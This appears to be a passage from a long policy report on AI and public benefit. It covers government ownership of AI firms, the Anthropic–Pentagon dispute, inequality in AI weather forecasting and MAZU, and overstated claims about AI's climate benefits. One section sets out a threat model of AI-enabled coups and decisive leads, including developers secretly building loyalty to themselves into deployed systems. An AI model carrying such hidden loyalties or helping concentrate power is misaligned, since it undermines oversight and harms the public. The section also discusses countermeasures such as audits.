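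The government may then be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. If it earns dividends from a flood-forecasting firm's military sales, it has less reason to object when the firm neglects its forecasts. Kalash therefore wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with limited voting rights and firm barriers against political control. Limited voting rights may not be enough. The US government did not ask for a board seat when it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, but it also writes the export rules, so it can still make its wishes known to the company.

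A large customer may be able to redirect a company's work without passing a law or owning shares. Suppose a small company earns 70 per cent of its revenue from a defence ministry and the rest from flood forecasts. If the ministry asks for the forecasting team's time, the company can hardly refuse. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because their agreement was small for a company that investors reportedly valued at more than $900 billion after its exclusion. Even so, Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

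A builder's refusal also does little to prevent the use if the customer can turn to another supplier. At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic.

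### The Genesis Mission

Some programmes build a system for both public research and national strategy from the start, so its purpose doesn't have to change later. The Genesis Mission, an American effort to speed up science with AI, was launched by President Trump in an executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

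Some of this could help everyone. Cheap fusion power, for example, would reduce emissions far beyond the United States. But the order's aims are national, including stronger security, "energy dominance" and technological leadership. Because the government announced these aims, pursuing them does not count as capturing the system for another purpose.

Results could easily move from science to weapons, because the Department of Energy also maintains America's nuclear warheads. The laser laboratory at Livermore that first achieved fusion ignition, in 2022, exists mainly to study how those warheads behave without exploding them. A model that predicts how materials respond to extreme heat and pressure would be useful for both fusion research and weapons work. The order also calls for rules on classification, export controls and intellectual property, so officials will be able to decide which results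 the rest of the world receives.

### From change of use to lasting dominance

Some researchers worry about a change of use that nobody could reverse, in which a builder turns AI developed for general benefit into a means of permanent control. The argument needs four premises:

1. General capabilities transfer from peaceful uses to the pursuit of power.
2. A lead in AI could become decisive, meaning so large that no rival could resist its holder.
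3. Whoever held such a lead would use it.
4. Others could not stop them in time.

If each premise has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a 6 per cent chance of being true. That is a high risk for an irreversible disaster, even though it is a low probability for a prediction.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a related danger in detail. It mainly covers how a small group could seize control of its own country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, cyber offence and weapons development. To dominate other countries, a state would need similar capabilities on a larger scale.

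For language models, the easiest premise to accept is that a system built for one use can be put to another. The military's use of Claude shows this, as does Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. The best objection is that helping an army is very different from winning a war for it. Weapons also need sensors, secure communications and great reliability, and Amodei thought current models were not reliable enough. The premise is much weaker for specialised climate tools. A better rainfall forecast might help an army choose a day to attack, but it would not give anyone lasting power.

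A decisive lead is less plausible while rivals are so close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so anyone with enough chips can run a model not far behind the leaders. But such estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers may have stronger ones they haven't released.

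Short gaps could also matter more if AI began to do most AI research. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast as before, seven months would bring almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace, and a follower seven months behind would lag by that much. But research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, which even very capable AI cannot produce quickly.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives another reason to doubt the coup argument, though it does not address that argument directly. It argues that capability does not turn quickly into power, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology makes much difference, and where mistakes are dangerous this can take decades. The Pentagon's experience counts somewhat against this view. Its agencies went from first using Claude to relying on it in a war in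 about two years, and then moved most of their classified work to other models in about six months. But this work was largely analysis and planning, and people still made the decisions, so it is weaker evidence of how soon an army would let AI replace its officers.

History gives some reason to hope that the holder of a decisive lead would not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to impose its rule on the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had to answer to voters, allies and their own generals.

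Davidson and his co-authors think that AI could weaken this kind of restraint. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their consent. The heads of an AI project might also secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later deployed, or keep the strongest capabilities for their own use. On this account, both sides of the Pentagon dispute raised a real problem, Anthropic by objecting to weapons that need no human consent and the Pentagon by objecting to a supplier that shapes how its systems behave.

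The remaining premise, that others could not stop the holder in time, depends partly on choices that governments and builders can still make. The coup paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, access to the strongest models for several independent groups, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust restrictions that leave powerful models in a few hands, because such restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. Having several providers prevents one builder from controlling an army's systems, but it also let the Pentagon replace the builder that said no.

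Courts are a slower check. Judge Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the designation and five days before the deadline for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, but the appeals court in Washington refused to grant Anthropic one in April because it did not want to manage military technology during a war. A group about to gain a decisive lead would probably also claim an emergency. Officers who could still refuse an order and rivals with comparable models would then be more important checks than the courts.

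## AI weather forecasts and disaster warnings: who is served

Even a weather model that gives its builder no lasting power can serve some places much better than others. The builder can also decide who receives the forecasts and on what terms. Accuracy, at least, is easy to check, since anyone with a thermometer or a rain gauge can compare the forecast with their own readings.

### How an AI forecast is made

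Conventional forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture will change in each cell. These calculations require a supercomputer. An AI model skips most of them because it has learned from decades of past weather what usually follows a given state of the atmosphere.

Weather records have many gaps, so developers usually train AI models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction that combines old observations with short forecasts from a modern physics-based model. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* reports that Pangu-Weather, an early AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, trained on 39 years of data.

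A forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which a forecasting centre makes from the latest satellite, balloon and ground readings. From this estimate, many models predict the weather six hours later, then use that prediction to predict the next six hours. Forty rounds produce a ten-day forecast, which Google's GraphCast model can complete in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

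Most AI forecasts still depend on physics-based systems for their starting state and for their training data, which is reconstructed past weather. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) expect the dependence on reconstructed weather to last until models trained only on observations perform as well. One candidate is Aardvark Weather, a British-led project that works directly from observations and published its results in 2025.

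### What can be shared cheaply

Sending a finished forecast or a copy of the model to another country costs almost nothing, but the measurements that go into a forecast are much more expensive. A weather balloon usually makes a single flight, so a country that wants daily data has to keep buying balloons. *Closing the gap in observations*, published by the United Nations' weather agency, WMO, reports that many stations in the least developed countries and small island states are out of service or report irregularly.

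Adapting a forecast to local conditions also requires data. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics-based model, IFS, at weather stations around the world. Before correction, IFS was more accurate in all three regions studied and at every forecast length. After a statistical correction for systematic errors, AIFS was more accurate in the tropics at every forecast length, although the difference was not significant at more than 70 per cent of locations. These corrections rely on past readings, so they are hardest to make where stations are scarce.

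An accurate forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people. Our World in Data notes that forecasters accurately predicted many of the deadliest disasters of recent decades, and that the common failure was poor communication. It cites a UN agency's estimate that about a third of the world, mostly in the poorest countries, had no early warning system. It also reports that high-income countries spend 15 to 20 times as much per person on weather and climate information as low-income countries.

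A builder that gives away a model has therefore supplied the part easiest to copy. Mozaffari and colleagues add that there is almost no rigorous evidence that AI-driven warning systems improve outcomes such as health. This is a reason to be careful with any provider's claims about lives saved, though it does not mean that the systems fail.

### Forecast accuracy in rich and poor countries

Weather forecasts were more accurate for some places than others well before AI models came into use. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2026), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, compared ECMWF's physics-based temperature forecasts from 1985 to 2020 with readings from weather stations, giving more weight to places with more people. They subtracted the normal temperature for the time of year, so that a forecast could not score well just by predicting that summer would be warm. They then measured how closely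 the predicted departures from normal matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

From 2011 to 2020, a seven-day forecast in a high-income country was on average about as accurate as a one-day forecast in a low-income country. For one-day forecasts, the difference in accuracy score between the two groups fell from 0.14 in the 1990s to about 0.10 in the 2010s, which still left low-income countries about 17 years behind. Rainfall forecasts were even more unequal. The pattern reversed for forecasts of monthly temperature up to six months ahead, where some tropical countries had the most accurate forecasts.

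Linsenmeier and Shrader then estimated how much several factors could each explain of the variation between countries. Latitude and longitude accounted for about 60 per cent. The density of weather stations and balloon sites accounted for about 7 per cent worldwide and 16 per cent in the tropics. About a third remained unexplained. Location matters so much mainly because tropical weather often comes from rising columns of warm, moist air, which can turn into storms within hours and are hard to predict.

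Better models could reduce part of the 60 per cent, however. Linsenmeier and Shrader cite experiments with finer-grained physics models which suggest that some of the tropical gap comes from the limits of current models. Still, no amount of funding would make tropical storms as predictable as large winter storms over Europe.

Seven per cent may also understate what new stations could do, because it describes the existing network. In experiments by Britain's Met Office, an average surface observation in Africa improved global forecasts nearly eight times as much as one in Europe, and one in South America 12 times as much. WMO's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* reports that new investment in observations could reduce forecast uncertainty by more than 30 per cent over Africa and by up to 20 per cent in the Pacific. Some of the improvement would reach other countries, so a rich country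 that paid for the stations would get better forecasts too.

Paying for equipment will not be enough on its own. At the two main daily observation times, weather stations in high-income countries report more than twice as often as those in low-income countries. About 76 per cent of high-income countries send the UN weather agency an official forecast for their capital, compared with 19 per cent of low-income countries.

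### Whether AI narrows the gap

AI has improved forecasts in most places, but researchers disagree about who has gained most. In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori (2025) compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics-based model. They counted the places where AIFS had smaller errors and tested whether income and population density predicted an improvement. AIFS was better across most regions and groups, but on average it worked best in densely populated areas with high incomes.

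ECMWF then ran its own check on temperature forecasts for the summer of 2025. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) found that AIFS beat the physics model at more than half of all grid points. Its advantage seemed to depend most on elevation in the northern hemisphere and on whether a point was on land or at sea in the southern. Income and urban development had weaker effects, which seemed to reflect how AIFS performs over land in general. In the northern hemisphere, its advantage was if anything less common in high-income areas. One season of data cannot settle the disagreement, so it is too early to say that AIFS benefits richer areas more.

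Both audits measured how much AIFS improved on an older model, so they do not show how accurate its forecasts are. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) measured errors directly, grouping the 2020 forecasts of six AI models by the income level of the country they covered. It covered temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and a measure of air pressure higher in the atmosphere. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, four of the six models had their largest errors in low-income countries. From 48 hours onwards, all six had larger errors the richer the country was.

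The models also differed in how evenly their errors were spread. Google's NeuralGCM seemed to have the most even errors at short range, and the Chinese model FuXi clearly did from about a week ahead. A government planning flood evacuations might therefore choose a different model than a government planning the following week's farm work.

Masi and Balestriero's results seem to contradict Linsenmeier and Shrader's, probably in large part because the two pairs define accuracy differently. In a tropical town, for example, the temperature might typically differ from the seasonal normal by 1°C and the forecast might typically be wrong by 0.8°C. In a northern city, those figures might be 5°C and 2°C. The town's forecast has the smaller error, but it is only 20 per cent better than assuming normal weather, while the city's is 60 per cent better. The town's forecast is more accurate by Masi and Balestriero's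 measure, and the city's would probably be more accurate by Linsenmeier and Shrader's.

The second measure is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to act on a forecast, because it shows how much the forecast adds to what residents already know. Masi and Balestriero also checked the models against ERA5 instead of station readings. Where there are few stations, ERA5 itself comes largely from a model, so a forecast can agree with it and still be wrong about the weather.

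AI forecasts have done less well in tests against local instruments. Russo (2026) reports that a team led by Ciira wa Maina ran GraphCast on a Swiss supercomputer and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African observatories, with a "sobering outcome".

Satellites may help more, because they cover poor countries as well as rich ones. Google's system for predicting rain over the next few hours does not need ground radar, which many countries lack. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) found that the system closed the accuracy gap between the global North and South for moderate rain of 2.4 millimetres an hour, but tended to predict too much heavy rain further ahead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the revised AIFS also predicted rain better than its predecessor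 and the physics model in both hemispheres and the tropics.

### Unequal accuracy without intent

Forecasts can be less accurate for some regions even when the builder favours no one. The ERA5 dataset is based on few observations in some regions, though it looks equally complete everywhere, and models trained on it learn its errors. Mozaffari and colleagues describe errors in ERA5 temperatures for the Ethiopian highlands, and ERA5 drying trends in the Amazon that do not appear in observations.

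The target used in training can add to the problem. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that models concentrate on regions with dense observations, mostly in the global North. The mechanism is probably less direct, because ERA5 supplies the same amount of training data for every region and developers commonly weight errors by area. But many models are trained to minimise the squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. In the example above, the squared error is 4 in the city and 0.64 in the town. Cutting both errors by 10 per cent would reduce the squared error by about 0.76 in the city and 0.12 in the town, so training puts much more weight on improving the city's forecast.

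Squared error also discourages bold predictions of storms. If a model predicts a violent storm 50 kilometres from where it strikes, squared error penalises it twice, once for predicting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain that did fall. A model can score better by predicting moderate rain over the whole area, which is much less useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate. This affects every country, but it does the most harm where people have little other protection.

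Olivetti and Messori call such choices passive design decisions, meaning that developers make them without considering their effect on different groups. For instance, the developers of AIFS gave it no information about income, so any link between income and accuracy must come through something else, such as terrain. These decisions are not capture, because nobody has steered the model towards the builder's interest. Developers can revise them, for example by giving more weight to places with many people and poor forecasts. But a correction that helps one region may make forecasts worse in another, so uneven accuracy does not prove neglect.

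### Comparing the providers

Differences in access are larger than the differences in accuracy measured so far. ECMWF issues AIFS forecasts four times a day, for up to 15 days ahead. It publishes the model's weights, and since October 2025 it has offered its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under an open licence, though it may charge for delivery. A weather office can use the forecasts without asking permission, but it depends on ECMWF continuing to produce them, which is ultimately up to the governments that fund ECMWF.

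Google published GraphCast's weights in 2023, which allowed Maina's team to test the model in Africa. Since June 2025, Google has also shown live cyclone forecasts on a public website. Forecasters can use the site for a second opinion, but it doesn't let a weather office adapt the model or keep using it if Google stops supporting it.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who use them to decide when to plant. The forecasts combined two foreign-built models, NeuralGCM and AIFS, with India's historical rainfall records, so the ministry did not have to build a global model itself. It provided the rainfall records and a way to reach farmers, which a foreign builder would have found hardest to supply.

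China's MAZU includes tools for issuing warnings as well as forecasts. The table compares it with the others.

| | Cost to users | Code and weights | Data it needs | Where it runs | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS | Free, apart from some delivery charges | Public | The centre's estimate of current weather | The centre's computers or the user's | The centre |
| Google's GraphCast | Free to download | Public | A starting state from a forecasting centre | The user's computers | Google, but users keep their copies |
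| India's monsoon forecasts | Free to farmers | Both AI models are public | Global weather data and Indian rainfall records | In India's case, farmers need only a phone | The ministry, for the messages |
| MAZU, cloud version | Free in trials | Partly public | Chinese satellites and global forecasts | Servers in China, Singapore and Cairo | China's weather service |
| MAZU, local version | Donated in some countries | Partly public | The same, plus local readings | The recipient's country | Shared, with upgrades from China |

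### MAZU's recipients and versions

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) presents its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, as a response to a United Nations initiative that aims to protect everyone with early warnings by the end of 2027. In July 2026 the system was in use in Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka, according to *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026), an article in a Hong Kong newspaper. That month China announced that it would support deployment in 30 countries over five years, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026). By October the CMA counted eight countries with the system and more than 50 testing it through the cloud, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

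These totals include systems at very different stages, so a listed country may have anything from a trial account to a system that forecasters use every day. ECNS's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026) reported in June that engineers were still calibrating Mongolia's version, which is meant to warn herders of extreme winters, and that Nigeria was only piloting the cloud service. A month later, Global Times (2026) listed Nigeria among the countries with customised versions.

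The cloud version requires no local computing or storage, so a small weather office can start quickly. But Global Times' *At MAZU's 'birthplace'* reports that Pakistan's forecasters found the service slow because it ran in China, and that the two countries then installed a dedicated server in Islamabad. The CMA has also set up servers in Singapore and Cairo. In November 2026 it launched a box that runs the platform locally, with or without a cloud connection, and delivered one to Sri Lanka.

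A server in Islamabad gives Pakistan more control than an account in Beijing, because the equipment would stay in Pakistan after a dispute. But the forecasts would get worse without fresh global data, and the CMA supplies the upgrades. Users can receive data for MAZU's satellite toolbox directly from China's satellites through their own ground stations, according to Meteorological Technology International's *CMA launches MAZU FengYun Satellite AI Box*. Unless the sender encrypts it, a broadcast is harder to withhold from one country than an internet account. The toolbox also contains open-source code that recipients can change. People's Daily's *中国の気象AI「MAZU(媽祖)」の航海記* reports that the CMA makes MAZU's AI models open source too, although publishing the models would not by itself let a country rebuild the whole service.

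China openly links MAZU to its foreign policy. State media present it as a way to help countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links. A new scholarship supports weather specialists from those countries, according to ARY News' *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026). The platform also predicts weather damage to goods on the China–Europe freight railway, which directly benefits Chinese trade. In the sharing model, these benefits are by-products for the builder, and they may explain why China is willing to pay for the rest of the platform.

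None of this is capture in itself. MAZU shows forecasts from China, Europe, the United States, Japan and Germany side by side, so Pakistan's forecasters can see when the Chinese model disagrees with the others. This is evidence against capture, because a builder trying to lock users in would have had reason to leave out rival forecasts.

China's help for Nepal also seems to have followed a real need. After a deadly mudslide at a border crossing between the two countries, the CMA gave Nepal a trial version of its MAZU early warning system on 29 August 2026 and a customised one by 22 September, according to Xinhua's *China delivers customized MAZU early warning solution to Nepal* (2026). Both countries had an interest in a safe crossing. The CMA says it will prioritise the least developed countries and small island states, but one case cannot show whether it generally does.

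### What recipients say about MAZU

Pakistan's weather officials have given the most detailed assessment. Furrukh Bashir, who directs research at the Pakistan Meteorological Department, told Global Times that forecasters previously had to collect information from separate workstations, and that earlier donor projects had been hard to sustain. He said that during the 2026 monsoon MAZU gave disaster agencies extra days to coordinate evacuations. His account is more credible than simple praise because it is specific and includes a complaint about the slow cloud service.

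The interview was still with a newspaper owned by China's ruling party. *China's meteorological early warning system helps Pakistan protect lives, livelihoods* (Malik, 2026), an article for China's state news agency, describes a wheat farmer who avoided losses and a man who moved his family before a flash flood. Both had followed warnings from Pakistan's weather department, which was issuing forecasts before it had MAZU. The article does not show whether those warnings would have been later or less accurate without MAZU.

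A useful evaluation would have to count missed floods and false alarms and compare them with the years before MAZU or with a competing system. No independent evaluation of this kind seems to be public. The UN weather agency, WMO, describes the programme favourably in *AI-powered meteorology supports Early Warnings for All*, but its support for the partnership is not a test of accuracy. The CMA's chief engineer, Pan Jinjun, told reporters that AI models have few examples of extreme weather to learn from and must become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them.

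MAZU may be as good as Pakistan's officials say, but to test it, outsiders would need its local versions and warning records, which mostly belong to governments. Outsiders have been able to test AIFS and GraphCast without their builders' help. Recipient governments could publish MAZU's warning records themselves, and they have good reason to do so before they let other systems lapse.

### Public data and private delivery

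Europe has a different problem, because its public agencies control the early stages of forecasting but not always the later ones. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) divides climate services into two stages. Upstream organisations, such as ECMWF and national weather services, collect observations and produce the basic forecasts and climate records. Downstream providers turn these into advice for particular users, such as farmers, city planners or insurers.

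Public bodies mostly run the upstream stage. Under agreements between governments, ECMWF runs its own supercomputers and has AI chips at its data centre in Bologna. Downstream providers use open data, but they also rely on commercial AI models and rented servers. The leading private climate-analytics firms use cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A city's AI flood adviser could therefore stop working if a foreign company changed its terms or a foreign government ordered the service cut off, even if the forecasts it uses were still free.

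Larosa and colleagues argue that policy has focused on keeping data open, which Europe has largely achieved, and has neglected the later dependence on commercial models. Their analysis covers European institutions, and its risk ratings come from the judgement of four assessors rather than a record of failures. Still, the US export order of June 2026 showed that the danger to services built on commercial models is real. Priorities may be different in much of Africa, since a weather office without working stations also has trouble collecting data in the first place.

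One argument for private companies in the downstream stage is that they often know their users better than a national agency does. An insurer, for example, can reasonably pay for a forecast tailored to the buildings it covers. Larosa and colleagues would therefore keep the core data and early warnings on public infrastructure and leave tailored products to a competitive market. This division may be hard to maintain once large insurers have better risk information than the public. A homeowner might then learn of a flood risk only when the insurer raises the premium.

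## AI for cutting emissions: claims, savings and profits

A company can't charge everyone who benefits from lower emissions, but it can sell the electricity, chips, software and patents involved. It therefore has more reason to develop what it can sell than what would avoid the most carbon.

In two projects by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies and builds AI systems for them, AI saved much more money than the avoided carbon was worth. Degot, Duranton and colleagues, in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, report that AI controls at a steelmaker cut emissions by 3 per cent, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, and costs by $40 million. At the European carbon price they quote, about $30 a tonne, the avoided carbon was worth about $7 million. At a European oil and gas company, AI avoided 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year, worth at most $165,000 at the same price, and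 saved $5 million to $10 million.

Both companies would have had good reason to buy the software even if cutting carbon emissions had been worth nothing, because the private gain in the sharing model was large enough on its own. This is encouraging because such savings don't depend on generosity. But it means that the software goes first to customers with high costs, who may not be the ones who could cut emissions the most.

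### Three working uses

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. If they are unsure how hard the wind will blow tomorrow, they keep gas or coal plants in reserve. On windy days they may also order wind farms to produce less than they could, which is called curtailment. A better forecast lets them schedule less reserve and use more of the wind. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), describes an AI forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous industry standard. As a result, Chile has used more wind power and curtailed less of it.

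AI can also adjust electricity demand. A building holds its warmth for a while, so software can turn the heating down when the grid is short of power and make up the difference later. In eight European countries, AI manages heating, ventilation and air conditioning this way through more than 1.5 million devices in 250,000 buildings. Together, these buildings can cut demand by 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large power stations.

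At the steelmaker's plant, thousands of sensors feed data to algorithms that predict how much energy production will need and find where the plant wastes it. BCG installed the controls within six months. Of these three uses, only the steelmaker's has a result reported in tonnes, and that figure comes from the consultants who built the system.

The results for wind and buildings are a smaller forecast error and some spare gigawatts. Converting these into carbon savings would require working out which power stations ran less because of the software. A company may also save money without cutting emissions. Spencer and Singh report that an AI platform in India helped solar generators reduce the penalties they pay for inaccurate forecasts, which benefits the generators whether or not coal plants burn less.

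The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) lists detecting methane leaks at oil and gas sites from satellite images as another promising use. Methane is the main component of natural gas, so an operator that repairs a leak has more gas to sell. But finding a leak reduces emissions only if the operator repairs it, and the IEA gives no measured result.

### How much credit the AI deserves

A tool's emissions saving is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been without it. Google's *2024 Environmental Report* estimates that fuel-efficient routes in its maps helped drivers avoid more than 2.9 million tonnes of emissions between late 2021 and the end of 2023. The estimate depends on the routes those drivers would otherwise have taken, which nobody observed.

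Google's solar mapping tool shows how much an estimate of avoided emissions can depend on the comparison used. The tool uses image recognition to estimate how much power a roof could produce. In its 2025 environmental report, Google linked it to 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) found in the footnotes that Google had counted the entire benefit of the solar panels on those roofs.

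Many of the owners would presumably have bought panels anyway. If the tool was decisive for one in 20 of them, it cut emissions by about 300,000 tonnes. That would still be 300 times its own emissions, so the tool could be well worth running even though the larger number is far too high an estimate of its effect.

### What the global estimates assume

The IEA calculated in 2025 that existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could reduce emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is 4 per cent of the roughly 35,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world released by burning fuel in 2024. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring. It also assumes widespread adoption, and the IEA warned that there was "no momentum" that could ensure this. It said the total effect could be marginal without better data, skills and regulation.

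Spencer and Singh's 2026 report puts a similar condition on its figure, an energy saving of 13.5 exajoules by 2035, or about 3 per cent of the energy that homes, vehicles and businesses use. Most successes so far have been individual projects. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle, and only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption is in places with open data policies. Even a profitable tool can fail to sell, because many regulated utilities earn an approved return on their investment in physical equipment. They may prefer to build a new power line when software would do the same job more cheaply.

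Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, arrived at a much larger number, 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035. They asked how far AI could make low-carbon products cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain, and assumed that sales would then follow the S-shaped curve of earlier technologies, slow at first and then fast. The total has three parts:

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (million tonnes) | What AI would have to do |
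|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,800 | Raise the output of existing wind and solar capacity by up to 20 per cent |
| Meat and dairy | 900 to 3,000 | Help plant-based and other alternative proteins win 18 to 50 per cent of the market, instead of 8 to 14 per cent |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 500 to 600 | Increase vehicle sharing, and make electric cars cheaper and easier to charge |

Food accounts for almost all of the range, and for more than half of the upper figure. Reaching that figure would require AI to help make substitutes that taste right and cost no more than meat and dairy in every category. The assumption for power is also demanding. Software can't increase the amount of sunshine, so the extra output would have to come from electricity that grids now waste and from better-run equipment.

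The estimates by the IEA and Stern's team provide little check on each other, because they overlap mainly in road transport. The IEA counted factories and buildings, which Stern and colleagues left out, while most of the savings in *Green and intelligent* come from food and power generation. Stern and colleagues said their data was too sensitive to publish. Systemiq, a consultancy where several of them work, holds the data, so outsiders can't easily test how much the result depends on the protein forecast. Both estimates are of potential savings, and neither includes a probability of achieving them.

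### Google's 5 to 10 per cent

The best-known estimate came from Google. In November 2023, two of its executives, Matias and Brandt (2023), wrote in *Accelerating climate action with AI* that AI could mitigate 5 to 10 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, citing a new report with BCG. A month later, Google and BCG executives writing in Fortune (2023) introduced the same range with "research shows" and compared it to the European Union's annual emissions.

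*Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) took the range from what it called a 2021 BCG study, which was the article by Degot and colleagues about the steelmaker and the oil company. The only basis that article gives for the range is the phrase "in our experience with clients". Degot and colleagues multiplied 5 to 10 per cent by the world's 53 billion tonnes of emissions to get a reduction of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". The 2023 report added the date of 2030, which the article had not given.

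Two steps in this chain are weak. The clients were companies that had hired consultants to find savings, whereas global emissions also come from cattle, rice fields and burning forests. Both projects in the article also fell short of the range, at 3 per cent and 1 to 1.5 per cent. Degot and colleagues explained that the steelmaker was already efficient before the project and that the rest of the industry could do better, which may be true but is a consultant's expectation about future customers.

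Google and BCG always presented the figure as a potential cut, not a promised one. Both companies sell the technology that would deliver it. Stern and colleagues criticised the estimate for this reason, and because it was not peer reviewed and did not disclose its full method. Joshi found that Google was still using the figure in April 2025, by then as an argument about regulation, in a policy roadmap addressed to the European Union. A government that relaxed its rules for data centres because it expected a climate benefit would be accepting definite drawbacks in return for a benefit that nobody had measured.

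### The 154 claims

Joshi then examined whether other claims had better support. He chose eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, *Green and intelligent*, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four publications by Microsoft or its staff. From these he collected 154 written statements that an AI application would reduce emissions. For each, he recorded the type of AI and the best kind of evidence cited.

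Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic work. Another 29 per cent cited corporate publications, 8 per cent cited the media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers, and 36 per cent cited nothing. Some of the citations were very poor. The citation for the IEA's claim that AI tools can avoid up to half of construction waste led to the website of a company that sells cost estimates. The website offered no evidence for the claim.

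Joshi classed 150 of the claims as "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition. The other four concerned general-purpose generative systems like chatbots, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. He found no case of a consumer chatbot leading to a substantial, verifiable reduction in emissions. The 97 per cent share is somewhat inflated, though, because his "traditional" category included claims too unclear to classify and generative systems with a narrow task, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports.

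Campaign groups opposed to fossil fuels commissioned the analysis and overstated its findings. Beyond Fossil Fuels' press release, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), calls 74 per cent of the claims "unproven", but that figure covers every claim without an academic citation. Citation is an imperfect test, because a company's own meter readings can be accurate and a published paper can be wrong. Joshi was more careful, and wrote that many of the examples included real, measured reductions. He also left out a well-known 2019 academic survey of AI's climate uses because it did not claim that AI would have a net benefit. Including it would probably have raised the academic share.

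The replies did not address individual claims. e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a repost of an article in The Guardian, quotes Google as saying its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who was not involved in the analysis, agreed that the AI that helps the climate is mostly the older, predictive kind.

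Spencer and Singh write that specialised models for science and energy typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models that now drive the growth in data centres. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since methods developed for chatbots have improved predictions in materials science, and some grid operators now use language models to search their records. Still, a government can welcome wind forecasting without accepting every new data centre.

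### A net account

A fair account of an AI system's effect on emissions has four terms:

net saving = S - R - C - F

S is the emissions the system avoids. R is rebound, the extra emissions that occur when savings make something cheaper or easier and people use more of it. C is the emissions from building and running the system. F is the emissions from any additional fossil fuel the system helps companies produce.

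C depends most on what the claim covers. A company that advertises a wind forecast needs to subtract only the computing behind that forecast, which may be tiny. A company that says AI as a whole will make up for its emissions must subtract all of its AI computing. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent from 2024, and Spencer and Singh project that they will use about 950 by 2030, or around 3 per cent of global demand. Consumption in AI-focused centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* cites an IEA projection that gas and coal will meet more than 40 per cent of the added demand up to 2030.

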